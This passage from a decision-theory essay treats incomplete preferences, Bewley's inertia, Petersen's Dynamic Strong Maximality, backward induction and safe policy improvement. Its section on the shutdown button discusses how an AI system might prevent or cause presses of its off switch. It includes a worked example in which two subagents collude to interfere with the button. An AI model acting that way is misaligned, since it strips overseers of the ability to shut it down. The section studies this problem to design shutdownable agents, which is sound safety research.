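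This is still Bewley's inertia only if a policy can be the default. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) states his condition in terms of acts, and in this literature an act is anything that assigns a payoff to each way the world might turn out. A policy does this once the description of the world includes the coming offers, so a policy can be the default. But the condition takes the default as given, so it is a further assumption that adopting a policy makes it the new default.

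### When every model would abandon the plan

When the plan is the default, only a unanimous vote of the models can end it. If the plan was undominated at the start and each model updates by Bayes' rule, such a vote can't happen at any later point that every model had given nonzero probability.

Let π be the plan, and let h be a history that every model gives some chance of arising if the agent follows π. Suppose that at h every model, after updating, prefers some other way of continuing, σ. Now consider a policy π′ that the agent could have chosen at the start. It is the same as π, except that it switches to σ at h. The two policies differ only if h comes about, so under model i the difference in their value at the start is

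V_i(π′) − V_i(π) = P_i(h) × [E_i(σ given h) − E_i(π given h)].

P_i(h) is the probability of h under model i, and the bracket is the expected gain under that model from switching once h has happened. Both are positive under every model, so π′ beats π under every model, which contradicts the assumption that π was undominated.

A weather forecast shows how the result works. Suppose a forecast arrives after the agent has taken A and before it is offered B, and that under both models the forecast is right 90% of the time. A dry forecast lowers the chance of rain from 10% to about 1% under one model, and from 80% to about 31% under the other. Refusing B is better than taking it whenever the chance of rain is below 40%, so after a dry forecast refusing B is better under every model. This means that the plan to take both bets whatever the forecast must have been dominated.

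The better policy is to take A and then take B only if the forecast is for rain. At the start, this is worth $12.95 under the 0.1 model and $5.60 under the 0.8 model, compared with $5 for taking both. An agent that knew the forecast was coming could have chosen this policy from the beginning, and abandoning it later would not be better under either model. After a forecast of rain, the chance of rain is 50% under the 0.1 model and 97% under the 0.8 model, so taking B is the better choice under both.

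A policy that only beats the default has no such protection, and shouldn't have it. For example, tossing a coin to decide whether to take both bets or neither is worth $2.50 under every model. But if the coin lands on neither, taking both bets anyway is better under every model.

A unanimous reversal is still possible where the proof's assumptions fail. If P_i(h) is zero for some model, π′ is not better than π under that model at the start. Switching to π′ may still be better under every model once h happens, although Bayes' rule doesn't determine that model's probabilities after h. The proof also assumes that P_i(h) is the same for both policies, which fails if someone can predict what the agent would do at h and acts on the prediction. Finally, it assumes that the agent considered π′ when it chose π.

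Economists call this kind of stability dynamic consistency. Hill (2019) argues that it concerns preferences over contingent plans. The relevant contingencies are therefore those the agent envisages and plans for, and a theorist shouldn't fix them independently. On this view, an agent that never considered that it might receive a forecast isn't inconsistent if it changes its mind because of one.

A unanimous preference is therefore stable in the sense just proved, as long as the history is possible under every model. The football example shows that this stability can disappear when an agent uses a worst-case ranking to compare options that the unanimous preference leaves unranked. To avoid this, *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* enlarges its panel of experts. Under its axioms, the enlarged panel must agree with the original one after information arrives, and it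 may never rank two options that the original panel left unranked. The paper then takes the most incomplete preference that meets these requirements and uses the worst-case ranking to complete it without creating inconsistency.

With the enlarged panel, the agent gives up the package of football bets at the start. It can instead keep its original two models and still follow through by making its plan the default. After the first match, dropping the second bet would cost $8 under model 2, so that model blocks it. This keeps the agent to its plan but doesn't make the models' agreement about the package more trustworthy.

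### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM), doesn't use a default. It builds on Strong Maximality, a rule for single choices that Richard Bradley proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Under Strong Maximality, the agent first drops any option if it strictly prefers another. It then drops any option it considers exactly as good as one it has dropped. The second step changes nothing for an agent with several models, because if two options have the same expected value under every model, the agent prefers the same options to both.

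The extra step matters for preferences that are not transitive. Bradley requires only Suzumura consistency, which means that if each option in a cycle is at least as good as the next, none is strictly better than the next. Unanimous preferences always meet this requirement.

DSM extends the rule to choices over time. At each choice, the agent finds which of its remaining plans are acceptable now. It may pick any of these that wasn't strictly worse than another of them earlier on.

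In Elga's example, the acceptable plans at the start are taking both bets, taking A alone and taking B alone. Refusing both is worse than taking both under every model. If the agent refuses A, its remaining options are taking B and refusing it, which are incomparable. A rule based only on the remaining options would allow either. DSM requires the agent to take B, because refusing both bets was worse than taking both, which was an option at the start.

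DSM also rules out a choice that Thornley's rule allowed, keeping a sure dollar when the agent could have reached two dollars by way of bet A. A DSM agent compares whole plans before it moves, and keeping the dollar is worse under every model than taking the bet on the way to the two dollars.

Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it is safe from both forcing and non-forcing money pumps. Whether DSM makes an agent invulnerable might depend on how the agent thinks about its future choices, so Petersen examines three ways it could do so.

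| Approach | What the agent does | When DSM makes it invulnerable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naive | Picks a plan by looking ahead, but reconsiders at every choice | With no chance events, or with chance events whose probabilities don't depend on what the agent plans to do after them |
| Sophisticated | Uses backward induction, so it considers only plans it would actually carry out | With or without chance events, even if their probabilities depend on its later plans |
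| Resolute | Picks a plan at the start and keeps to it | By construction |

Petersen proves that reconsidering does no harm for a naive agent. A plan that is acceptable now will still be acceptable later, and any continuation that is acceptable later was already acceptable at the start.

The proof about abandoned plans also needed this condition on chance events. The condition fails in Sequential Transparent Newcomb, a decision problem by Brian Skyrms and Gerard Rothfus in which the probability of what the agent sees depends on what it plans to do afterwards. Sophisticated agents can handle such cases.

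Backward induction normally assumes that each choice has a definite solution, so it must be extended when options are incomparable. Petersen uses Wlodek Rabinowicz's method, in which the agent solves the rest of the problem once for each tied option and then compares the solutions. Petersen shows that Strong Maximality with this method can still leave an agent with a dominated plan, because backward induction compares options only locally; DSM prevents this.

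All these results assume that the agent has fixed preferences and precise beliefs, so the incompleteness in its preferences comes from what it values. Petersen's agents therefore differ from an agent with several models, which knows what it values but whose models assign different probabilities. The difference doesn't matter for Elga's bets. No chance event comes between the two offers, so the four possible holdings can serve as the outcomes, and the models' unanimous ranking of them as the agent's preference. But the results don't automatically cover decision trees in which the models disagree about events between one choice and the next.

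Petersen returned to the subject in *Dynamic choice without the completeness axiom*, which PhilPeople lists as forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*. The paper starts from a possible conflict between the view that preferences need not be complete and the view that a rational agent's choices over time must be consistent. It then characterizes the most permissive preference-based rule of its kind for an agent with incomplete but transitive preferences.

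### Free to choose, or bound to the default

DSM works only if an agent is free to choose between incomparable options. In the dollar example, an agent that tried to follow both DSM and inertia would have no permissible first step, since DSM rules out keeping the dollar and inertia rules out exchanging it for bet A.

The same thing happens in Elga's example if the agent has refused A. DSM requires it to take B, while inertia requires it to refuse B.

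Because DSM leaves an agent free to choose among plans, the agent may do worse than the default under one of its models. For example, it may take A alone, which is worth −$5 under the 0.8 model. It may also plan to take both bets, accept A, and then stop, because A alone was acceptable from the start. DSM therefore requires only that the agent follow some plan that no other plan beat, which may not be the plan it first chose.

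An agent that wants its plan to beat the default under every model therefore needs to keep to that plan. It can do this with inertia if the plan is the default. The plan may include steps that some model would have vetoed if they had been proposed alone. For the agent with the dollar, the plan "take bet A, then exchange it for two dollars" wins the vote at the start. Once the agent holds bet A, keeping it is better than exchanging it under the 0.1 model but worse under the 0.8 model, so the agent makes the exchange.

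### Does the agent end up with complete preferences?

Petersen was responding to Wentworth and Lorell, who by Petersen's account argued that incomplete preferences make agents follow strictly dominated strategies. DSM answers that argument but raises another concern, which Petersen calls the trammelling concern. An agent that avoids every dominated plan may end up behaving just like an agent with complete preferences, so that its incomplete preferences no longer make any difference. Petersen uses "trammelling" to mean that repeated choices shrink the set of options the agent may pick.

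Petersen's reply, written with Eric Chen, relies on Bradley's distinction between the choices an agent's preferences permit, the choices they require, and the choices the agent actually makes. They illustrate it with a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, which are equally far away in different directions. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, an observer can predict that it will end up there. But this doesn't show that the mule prefers hay to water, since it could have set off toward the water.

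Similarly, a DSM agent that has refused bet A will certainly take B. The plan of taking B alone was one of three it could have picked, and all three were permissible when it chose. The agent selects plans, so any later predictability was already part of the plan it selected. (This argument covers offers that the agent could foresee, and Petersen has separate results for offers it had not conceived of.)

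In the discussion below *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objected that this only moves the completion of the agent's preferences to the start. As he understood the rule, the agent picks one of the permitted plans at the start and then behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit that plan. Those preferences are complete even if it isn't known in advance which ones the agent will act on.

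Petersen replied with an example of a single choice. Suppose the options are Elga's bet A, A plus a dollar, and his bet B. The agent will never pick plain A, since A plus a dollar is better under every model. Suppose it picks B. This doesn't show that it prefers B to A plus a dollar, because it might pick A plus a dollar if it faced the same menu again. It isn't indifferent between them either. If it were, it would have to prefer B to plain A, but it might well pick plain A from a menu with only those two. Petersen argues that choosing a plan at time zero is a choice of this kind, so it doesn't make the agent's preferences complete.

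The rain ticket from the discussion of exact prices shows how both of them can be right. An agent that adopts a cut-off of 50 cents and keeps to it looks like someone who thinks the chance of rain is 50%. More generally, if the agent can draw lots, any undominated policy maximizes some weighted average of the models, so an observer can't detect the incompleteness from a single run of choices. But the agent could just as well have picked 40 cents, and it might do so if it started again with the same models.

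Petersen's test for a gap in preferences uses the whole set of permitted options. If one option gets slightly better and the others are still permitted, the agent wasn't indifferent between that option and the others. A designer who knows the agent's decision rule can apply this test, but an observer who sees only one run can't.

Wentworth later put his question in terms of revealed preferences, which are those an observer could infer from the agent's behavior. Petersen answered that an observer can learn less from choices than economists often assume. A person who picks one option over another may prefer it, may be indifferent, or may be unable to compare the two. Under uncertainty, the choice also depends on the person's beliefs, so an observer can't work out both beliefs and preferences from the choice alone. Petersen cares about preferences because they help to predict future choices,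 and an observer who wrongly infers a strict preference will predict those choices badly.

### The shutdown button

The dispute matters for Thornley's proposal to make AI systems easier to shut down. Suppose humans can shut a system down by pressing a button. If the system strictly prefers some futures in which it runs for longer, it has a reason to stop people from pressing the button, and if it prefers some in which it shuts down sooner, it has a reason to get the button pressed. Thornley wants the system to have no preference between futures that differ in when it shuts down, but to have preferences among futures in which it shuts down at the same time. It could then pursue its goals competently without trying to influence whether the button is pressed.

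In Petersen's account, much depends on a principle called Timestep Near-Dominance, which roughly requires that the system have no preference against shifting probability between futures with different shutdown times. If only one kind of future were permissible at the start, the system would have a preference against shifting probability away from it. Petersen therefore cares about which plans are permissible in advance.

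Wentworth thought that what the system does after choosing a plan matters more. If it starts with a plan in which nobody presses the button, and then prevents anyone from changing this, it doesn't help that it could have picked another plan. Petersen agreed that having several permissible plans isn't enough for safe shutdown, and said that the rest of Thornley's proposal adds requirements on how the system picks among them.

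Wentworth also pictured the system as two subagents, each with a veto. One always prefers the button pressed and ranks only futures in which someone presses it, while the other always prefers it unpressed and ranks only futures in which nobody does. He worried that the two might trade, leading the system to cause a press in some situations and prevent one in others.

Made-up numbers can illustrate how the trade could work. Suppose two situations are equally likely, and humans would press the button only in situation 2. The pressed-button subagent values a press at 3 in situation 1 and at 1 in situation 2. The unpressed-button subagent values no press at 1 in situation 1 and at 3 in situation 2. Each gets 0 otherwise.

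| Policy | Pressed-button subagent | Unpressed-button subagent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the button to the humans | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cause a press in situation 1, prevent it in situation 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Both subagents prefer the policy of interfering, so it passes a vote on policies. DSM also rules out leaving the button alone, because that policy is dominated.

Petersen replied that the results about DSM don't rely on subagents, and that building one agent out of several differs from building a single agent with incomplete preferences. A faithful representation would also need more than two voters. With one pressed future and two unpressed ones, one better than the other, five complete rankings fit the system's preferences, because the pressed future can come first, last, in between, or level with either of the others. But extra voters wouldn't necessarily block the trade. In the table,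 the total chance of a press is one half under either policy, so how much a voter favors a press in general makes no difference. The policy of interfering puts each outcome in the situation where it is worth more. Petersen accepted that collusion seems to be the main initial obstacle to building a system with incomplete preferences out of subagents.

Under step-level unanimity, the agent would leave the button alone in this example. The unpressed-button subagent would veto causing a press in situation 1, and the pressed-button subagent would veto preventing one in situation 2, because each would lose 1 unit. The rule prevents this trade for the same reason that it makes the agent give up Elga's sure $5.

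## How hard each rule is to compute

Suppose an agent has two models and expects ten rounds of offers, with two possible offers in each round. Under step-level unanimity without foresight, the agent checks only the offer that arrives in each round, once with each model. This takes 20 comparisons in all, and an eleventh round would add two more.

A policy needs an instruction for every possible offer history, including those that may never occur. There are two possible histories in the first round, four in the second and 1,024 in the tenth, which makes 2,046 in total. For each one, a deterministic policy (one without randomness) says either accept or decline. The agent's own earlier choices follow from the policy, so they don't need separate instructions. There are therefore 2^2,046 deterministic policies, a number with 616 digits, and adding an eleventh round would more than square that number.

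No computer could run a vote on each of these policies. An agent with a single model can instead use backward induction, which builds the best policy one choice at a time, starting from the last. Even if the agent treats every combination of past offers and past choices as a separate decision point, it needs only 699,050 comparisons, one at each point. With several models, this method works only if good choices at each point still produce a good policy.

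### Plans fixed in advance and choices made on arrival

*Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2011) compares two ways of solving a decision tree. A normal form solution is a set of complete plans, and the agent picks one at the start. An extensive form solution is a set of permitted options at each decision point, and the agent picks one when it gets there. The results cover any rule that sorts the options on a menu into acceptable and unacceptable ones. One such rule is unanimity without a default, which accepts an option if no other option on the menu is better under every model.

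A rule is subtree perfect if its solution for a later part of the tree doesn't depend on the rest of the tree. For example, suppose someone plans to turn down scones and then choose ice cream over cake. If their rule is subtree perfect, they will also choose ice cream over cake when scones were never offered.

Unanimity isn't subtree perfect, because what it permits now can depend on an offer that is no longer available. For example, once the agent has refused Elga's bet A, refusing B as well is acceptable if the choice about B is considered alone, but not if it is considered as part of the full tree, where the agent could have taken both bets. Elga in effect argues that such a rule can't be a requirement of rationality, using the example of Sally, who must accept B only if she has refused A.

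Huntley and Troffaes prove that a rule is subtree perfect if and only if it meets three conditions. It must treat two options alike if they have the same outcome in every case that is still possible. Once an event has happened, the agent's choice must not depend on what it would have got if the event hadn't happened. Finally, the rule must come from a total ordering, in which one of any two options is at least as good as the other. Unanimity can't meet this last condition, because it leaves some options incomparable.

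They also show that subtree perfectness goes together with agreement between the two forms of solution. The forms agree if the options permitted at each point generate exactly the acceptable plans. An extensive form solution can achieve this for Elga's tree by permitting only B after the agent refuses A, but a small change to the example makes it impossible. In the changed version, the agent is offered A if a fair coin lands heads and B if it lands tails, and the coin is independent of the weather in every model.

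| Plan | p = 0.1 | p = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take whichever bet comes | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Take A, decline B | 6.25 | −2.5 |
| Decline A, take B | −3.75 | 5 |
| Decline whichever bet comes | 0 | 0 |

Unanimity rules out always declining, because that plan is worse than always accepting under every model, but it allows the other three plans. An extensive form solution sets permissions separately at each decision point. To allow all three plans, it has to permit both accepting and declining after heads, and both after tails, so it also permits always declining.

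Huntley and Troffaes consider subtree perfectness desirable and advise thinking carefully before giving it up. They mention Teddy Seidenfeld's way of keeping it, in which the agent treats its own later choice between incomparable options as an event it knows nothing about. But an agent that does this may refuse both of Elga's bets. It may refuse A because accepting could lead to holding A alone, which under the 0.8 model is $15 worse than refusing A and then taking B. It may then refuse B too.

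### What backward induction returns

A rule can fail to be subtree perfect and still allow backward induction. *Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2011) describes a version that doesn't need a single best option at each point.

1. At each of the last decisions, the agent drops an option only if another is better under every model. It keeps all the rest.
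2. It moves back one step, combines the surviving options into longer plans, and again drops any plan that another beats under every model.
3. It repeats this until it reaches the start of the tree.

The step-level agent with foresight also worked backward through Elga's bets, but it used inertia to settle the choice about B before it considered A, and it ended up with neither bet. Here the agent leaves the choice about B open, keeping both "add B" and "stop" after accepting A, and both "take B" and "take nothing" after refusing A. At the start it compares the four resulting plans and drops only the one that refuses both bets.

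For unanimous preferences, this method returns exactly the undominated deterministic plans, provided every model gives every possible state of the world a positive probability. As the proof about abandoned plans showed, an undominated plan never contains a continuation that another beats under every model, so the method never discards an undominated plan. It also discards every dominated plan, because even if the plan that beats it has already been discarded, some surviving plan beats both. If some model gives a later point zero probability, the method may discard a plan that a vote at the start would have kept.

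Backward induction isn't reliable for an agent that ranks options by their lowest expected value, because it can return a plan that the agent ranks below another available plan. This happened when the agent refused both football bets because it would learn one result before the second offer.

Huntley and Troffaes work through an example about drilling for oil. Drilling costs $70,000 and brings in $0, $120,000 or $270,000. Before deciding, the driller can pay $10,000 for a test with three possible results. There are ten plans, two without the test and eight ways of responding to its results. After the worst result, the models disagree about whether to drill, and their estimates range from a loss of about $9,600 to a gain of about $11,500. After either of the other results, every model favors drilling. Of the eight plans with the test, this leaves only drilling whatever the result and drilling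 unless the result is the worst one. Drilling without the test beats both under every model, by at least $7,900. The driller never has to compare more than three plans at once.

The answer can include more than one plan. In another of their examples, a walker can buy a newspaper for its weather forecast before deciding whether to take a waterproof. With exact probabilities, the forecast is worth buying at any price up to 1.2 units. With a set of models around those probabilities, the walker should buy it if the price is below 0.58 and shouldn't if it is above 1.58. Between those prices, three plans survive: buying the paper and following its advice, taking the waterproof without buying the paper, and leaving the waterproof at home without buying the paper.

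The more the models disagree, the fewer plans the agent can drop, and it has to store all the rest. Huntley and Troffaes expect the list of stored plans to become too long for large trees when the models differ widely. As a partial remedy, they suggest dropping a plan early only if its highest expected value is below another plan's lowest. This test takes less computation because the agent needs only two numbers for each plan. It removes fewer plans, but the agent gets the same answer if it applies the full unanimity test to the plans left at the start of the tree.

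### Beating the default without listing policies

An undominated plan may still be worse than the default under some model, so policy-level unanimity needs a further test. The agent can't apply that test point by point, because adding B to A would then fail the test under the 0.1 model, and the agent would discard the plan that wins at the start.

If the agent can draw lots, it can search for a suitable policy without listing policies at all. For each complete path through the tree, let x be the probability that the agent makes all the choices on that path, supposing that the offers and events on it occur. The value of the policy under model i is then the sum, over all complete paths, of

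x × P_i(offers and events on the path) × payoff at the end of the path.

The probabilities and payoffs are fixed numbers, so the value is a weighted sum of the unknown x's. The x's must also be consistent, meaning that at each decision point the numbers for accepting and declining add up to the number for the path that led there. As before, the agent wants the policy whose smallest gain over the default is largest, so it looks for the largest g such that

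V_i(π) − V_i(default) ≥ g for every model i.

This is a linear program, so standard software can solve it in time that grows moderately with the problem's size. If g is above zero, the policy beats the default under every model and is also undominated. For Elga's bets, g is $5.

With ten rounds and two possible offers in each, the program has about 1.4 million unknowns, which is large but manageable. The number of policies therefore overstates the difficulty. But the tree grows about fourfold with every round, and with twenty rounds it has about 733 billion decision points.

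### Improving on a baseline policy

Engineers usually avoid writing out such a tree by describing the problem as a Markov decision process. This has a set of states and actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of the next states. The current state includes everything about the past that matters for the future, so an agent with one model can plan over states, however many histories lead to each one.

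Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, use this framework for problems like that of a company that will replace its current strategy only with one that is sure to do no worse. The current strategy is the baseline, π_B. From past data, the company estimates how likely each action is to lead to each state, along with a limit on the error for each state and action. The set Ξ contains every model within those limits. If ρ(π, ξ) is the expected total reward of policy π under model ξ, with later rewards discounted, the company wants the policy that achieves

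max over π of min over ξ in Ξ of [ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π_B, ξ)].

This is policy-level unanimity with the baseline as the default. If the result is positive, the policy beats the baseline under every model in the set. The result can't be negative, because the company can always keep the baseline, which gives a difference of zero. The company can set the error limits so that Ξ contains the true model with, say, 95% probability. Whenever Ξ does contain the true model, the chosen policy is no worse than the baseline.

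A common alternative is to adopt a new policy only if its lowest value under any model in Ξ is above the baseline's highest. Petrik and colleagues give an example in which this test rejects a better policy. The baseline makes a poor choice in a state that the company understands well, and the best choice in a state that it doesn't. The better policy corrects only the poor choice. Its value is 11 against the baseline's 10 under one model, and −9 against −10 under another. It gains 1 under both, but fails the test because −9 is below 10. As with Elga's pair, the uncertainty cancels when the agent compares the two policies under each model.

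The best policy may need to choose at random. In another example, the baseline competes with two deterministic policies, P and Q.

| Policy | Model 1 | Model 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 2 | 1 |
| P | 3 | 1 |
| Q | 2 | 2 |
| Toss a fair coin between P and Q | 2.5 | 1.5 |

P gains nothing under model 2, and Q gains nothing under model 1. No deterministic policy guarantees any gain, but the coin toss guarantees a gain of 1/2. However, Grand-Clément (2026) points out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that a random policy for medical treatment would leave part of the decision to a random number generator, which would be hard to explain to the people carrying it out.

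### Why counting the votes can be hard

Petrik and colleagues prove that their problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for a large class of problems that have no known ones. Even finding the model under which a single given policy compares worst with the baseline is NP-hard. An agent may therefore be unable to tell in a reasonable time whether every model approves of a given policy.

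If the agent needed only the worst case for the new policy, it could find the worst transition probabilities one state at a time. But the same probabilities affect the baseline, and a change that hurts the new policy may hurt the baseline more. The proof uses this conflict to encode the logic problem of marking each of many statements true or false so that every condition on a list holds. The model's transitions in certain states represent these choices, and the new policy compares as badly as possible with the baseline only if some set of choices meets every condition.

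The problem is this hard even though the errors in Ξ can vary separately for each state and action, much as in a product set. The sum formula for product sets doesn't help because it only works when the payoffs are separate. In a Markov decision process, what happens in one state affects how often the agent reaches the others.

The problem becomes easy if the company knows exactly how the baseline behaves. The baseline then has the same value under every model, so the policy that beats it by the most in the worst case is the one with the highest worst-case value. Existing methods can find that policy in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In Elga's example, the baseline is refusing both bets, which is worth zero under every model, so a policy beats it under every model exactly when the policy's lowest expected value is above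 zero.

Petrik and colleagues base their approximate method on this special case. The company sets the error to zero for every action the baseline would take, leaves the other errors as they are, and solves the easier problem. They give two reasons why this may work. Companies often collect their data while following the baseline, so they know most about the baseline's actions. Errors also often affect the old and new policies alike, so they have little effect on the difference between the two. But Petrik and colleagues prove safety only for the exact solution and two more cautious methods.

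They tested it on two simulated problems. One was a grid of 12 columns and 3 rows, representing a customer's progress through a website and satisfaction. The baseline was the policy that would be best if satisfaction were ignored. Averaged over 40 runs, the approximate method did much better than the other methods when there was little data, because it kept the baseline in poorly understood states and changed it elsewhere. Trusting the estimated model could leave the company much worse off than keeping the baseline. The data came from random actions, so the method did well without the extra knowledge of the baseline's actions that is supposed to justify it.

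The other problem was deciding when to buy and sell electricity with a battery. The baseline simplified it by using 3 price levels instead of 10. The battery's physics were known and only price movements were uncertain, which greatly reduced the data needed. The approximate method did best in most cases, but the results were averages of only five runs.

### Later results on several models

An agent with a short list of models can easily check a policy by calculating its value under each one. Finding the policy with the best worst-case value can still be hard. According to *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), this problem is NP-hard when policies may randomize but depend only on the current state and the time. The paper concentrates on sets of just two models.

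Replacing the vote with a weighted average doesn't remove the difficulty. Grand-Clément shows that finding an undominated policy by choosing some weights and solving the resulting problem can be NP-hard if the models disagree about transitions. *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games* (2022) shows that, for the plain average over several decision processes, finding the best single policy is NP-hard with as few as three steps, and so is guaranteeing a policy that achieves even slightly more than 7/8 of the best average. *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (2024) offers a practical method for maximizing a weighted average, but the method takes the weights as given and doesn't compare the policy with a baseline.

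*On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) shows how the difficulty depends on what the agent can observe. The problem is to find the policy with the highest worst-case reward over a finite list of models and a fixed number of steps. In the table, "P" means solvable in polynomial time. NP-complete problems are among the hardest whose solutions are quick to check. PSPACE-complete problems are thought to be harder still. They are among the hardest that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though solving them may take an enormous amount of time.

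| What the agent observes | One model | Several models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The full state | P | PSPACE-complete |
| Part of the state | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Nothing | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Extra models add the most difficulty for an agent that sees the full state. With one model, it knows everything relevant about its situation, but with several, the identity of the true model acts as a hidden part of the state. Its best action may then depend on the whole history, because past observations are evidence about which model is true. Extra models don't change the complexity class for an agent that already had to track a hidden state, or for one that observes nothing and so can't learn which model is true. Restricting the agent to simpler policies helps only a little. Bovy and colleagues show that if the agent may use only its latest observation and the time, the problem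 falls in a class between NP and PSPACE.

These results concern the worst-case reward, but they also apply to beating a baseline. To find out whether any policy gets a reward of at least 100 under every model, one can add an option at the start that stops immediately with a reward of exactly 100, and make that option the default. Such a policy exists if another policy does at least as well as the default under every model, so a fast way to answer questions about baselines would also answer the original question.

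Some narrower problems are much easier. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) studies whether to treat different kinds of people when hidden factors may have influenced who received treatment in the past. The data then give only a range for the treatment's effect on each kind of person. The rule with the largest guaranteed improvement over a baseline keeps the baseline's decision whenever that range includes zero, so applying inertia to each decision separately also gives the best policy here. Similarly, voting on separate offers loses no guaranteed gain for product sets. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) extends its method for learning policies from such data to improving on a baseline. In its experiments, only this method kept performing well as the influence of hidden factors grew.

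*Safe Output Feedback Improvement with Baselines* (2024) applies the same idea to automatic controllers, such as those that regulate machines. Engineers use experimental data to estimate a set of systems that probably includes the real one, then look for a controller that does better than the existing one on every system in the set. In the paper's example, the controller with the best worst case hardly responds at all. If the engineers instead look for an improvement over the existing controller, they end up keeping it, because they can't be sure that any other would be better.

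None of these results gives a fast exact method for the general problem that Petrik and colleagues posed. An agent with a long horizon therefore has to use an approximation, restrict itself to problems with a helpful structure, or aim for less than the best guaranteed improvement.

### A finite calculation in each period

In *Knightian Decision Theory, Part II. Intertemporal Problems* (1987), Bewley develops maxmin programming, a counterpart to dynamic programming, which is the standard technique behind backward induction. He also shows that an agent may not need detailed contingent planning to achieve a maximal program, his term for an undominated policy. In certain circumstances, the agent needs only a finite calculation in each period, which ignores distant future states and could also ignore unlikely contingencies. Bewley compares such an agent to a satisficer, someone who settles for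 a good enough option instead of searching for the best.

There are often many undominated policies, so an agent that needs only one may have an easy task. Suppose the agent will be offered ten of the tickets that pay $1 if it rains, one after another, at prices that reveal nothing about the weather. It can buy whenever the price is below 50 cents. This policy is best for an agent that puts the chance of rain at 0.5. Because 0.5 is a weighted average of the 0.1 and 0.8 models' estimates, no other policy does better under both models. The agent makes ten comparisons and never has to consider which prices might come later.

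An undominated policy may still do worse than the default of never buying. If each price is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1, the 50-cent rule has an expected loss of 75 cents over the ten tickets under the 0.1 model. A cut-off of 15 cents has an expected gain under both models, but only because of the price forecast. If every ticket cost 14 cents, each purchase would have an expected loss of 4 cents under the 0.1 model. Step-level unanimity gives a cut-off of 10 cents. That policy is also undominated, because it is the best one under the 0.1 model, and it has no expected loss under either model whatever the prices turn out to be.

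## When future offers are unknown

In Elga's example, the agent knows from the start that both offers are coming. A vote on policies needs this kind of information, because a policy's value depends on what the agent will get the chance to do. Often, though, an agent knows only that an offer might come and has some idea how probable it is. It may also meet an offer it had never conceived of, and so had given no probability. Step-level unanimity in its simple form is unaffected, because it needs no forecast of future offers.

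### A second bet that may not come

Suppose someone offers bet A now, and bet B follows with probability q. Whether B comes doesn't depend on the weather or on what the agent did about A. If p is again the chance of rain, the policy "take A, and take B if it comes" is worth

15 − 25p + q(25p − 10).

| Chance that B comes | p = 0.1 | p = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.50 | −5 |
| 0.25 | 10.63 | −2.50 |
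| 0.5 | 8.75 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 6.88 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |

The 0.1 model approves of this policy whatever q is. Under the 0.8 model the policy is worth 10q − 5, so that model approves only if q is above 1/2.

An agent that knows q and can choose at random doesn't need q to be so high. It can take A with probability q, and take B whenever it comes. Its overall chance of holding each bet is then the same, so the terms in p cancel and the policy's expected gain is $5q under both models. If q is 0.2, for example, that is $1. The gain is no longer certain, though, because the agent may end up with only one of the bets.

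More opportunities to trade also help. In a comment quoted in the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth suggested that using a small decision tree implicitly assumes that many trades will never be offered, and that this kind of problem should matter less in a larger world. Suppose four people each have an independent 20% chance of offering B. The probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. Taking A and then the first B offered is therefore worth about 90 cents under the 0.8 model, so the policy passes.

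All of this requires the models to have a usable estimate of q. If they instead allow any q from 0 to 1, and the set pairs each value with each chance of rain, then every policy that might take a bet fails the vote.

- If the policy might take A, the model with p = 0.8 and q = 0 vetoes it. B never comes under that model, so the expected loss is $5 times the chance of taking A.
- If the policy never takes A but might take B, the model with p = 0.1 and q = 1 vetoes it. The expected loss is $7.50 times the chance of taking B.

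The agent therefore refuses both bets, just as it would under step-level unanimity. A rough estimate of q can be enough to avoid this. If every model's estimate of q is at least 40%, the agent can take A with 70% probability and take B whenever it comes. This policy has an expected gain of at least 50 cents under every combination. If q might be as high as 1, a policy like this exists only when the lowest estimate is above 30%.

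### When the other side withholds B

An agent that takes A and never gets B is left with a bet that loses $10 if it rains, which it would have refused under step-level unanimity. This doesn't show that the vote was a mistake, because even if q is 0.6 and B fails to come 40% of the time, the policy still has an expected gain of $1 under the 0.8 model. The greater danger is that q may depend on someone who gains when B doesn't come.

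A counterparty that takes the other side of both bets is certain to lose $5. If it takes the other side of A alone, its expected gain in dollars is 25p − 15, where p is the chance of rain. That is $5 if p is 0.8. So a counterparty that expects rain does best to promise B, get the agent to take A, and then withhold B.

A counterparty that learns the weather before deciding whether to offer B can do even better by offering B only if it will stay dry. An agent that takes each bet it is offered then loses $10 if it rains and gains only $5 if it doesn't, an expected loss of $7 under the 0.8 model. The offer of B is now evidence of dry weather, so an agent that updates on the offers it receives should refuse B.

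The counterparty could also demand a fee for B. An agent that uses unanimity and inertia wouldn't pay, because under the 0.1 model A alone is better than both bets. The kind of agent Chandler defends looks ahead and ranks options by their lowest expected value. It takes A because it expects B to follow on the original terms. If the counterparty then asks for $9, the agent pays, because A alone has a lowest expected value of −$5, while holding both bets after the fee means a certain loss of $4. If it had foreseen the fee, it would have refused A. A rule that secures $5 when the agent knows the offers can therefore lead to a sure loss when the agent is wrong about them.

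Past experience may not protect the agent. If it has refused A a hundred times and been offered B each time, it has learned only what happens after a refusal. A counterparty can keep offering B to agents that refused A and withhold it from those that accepted.

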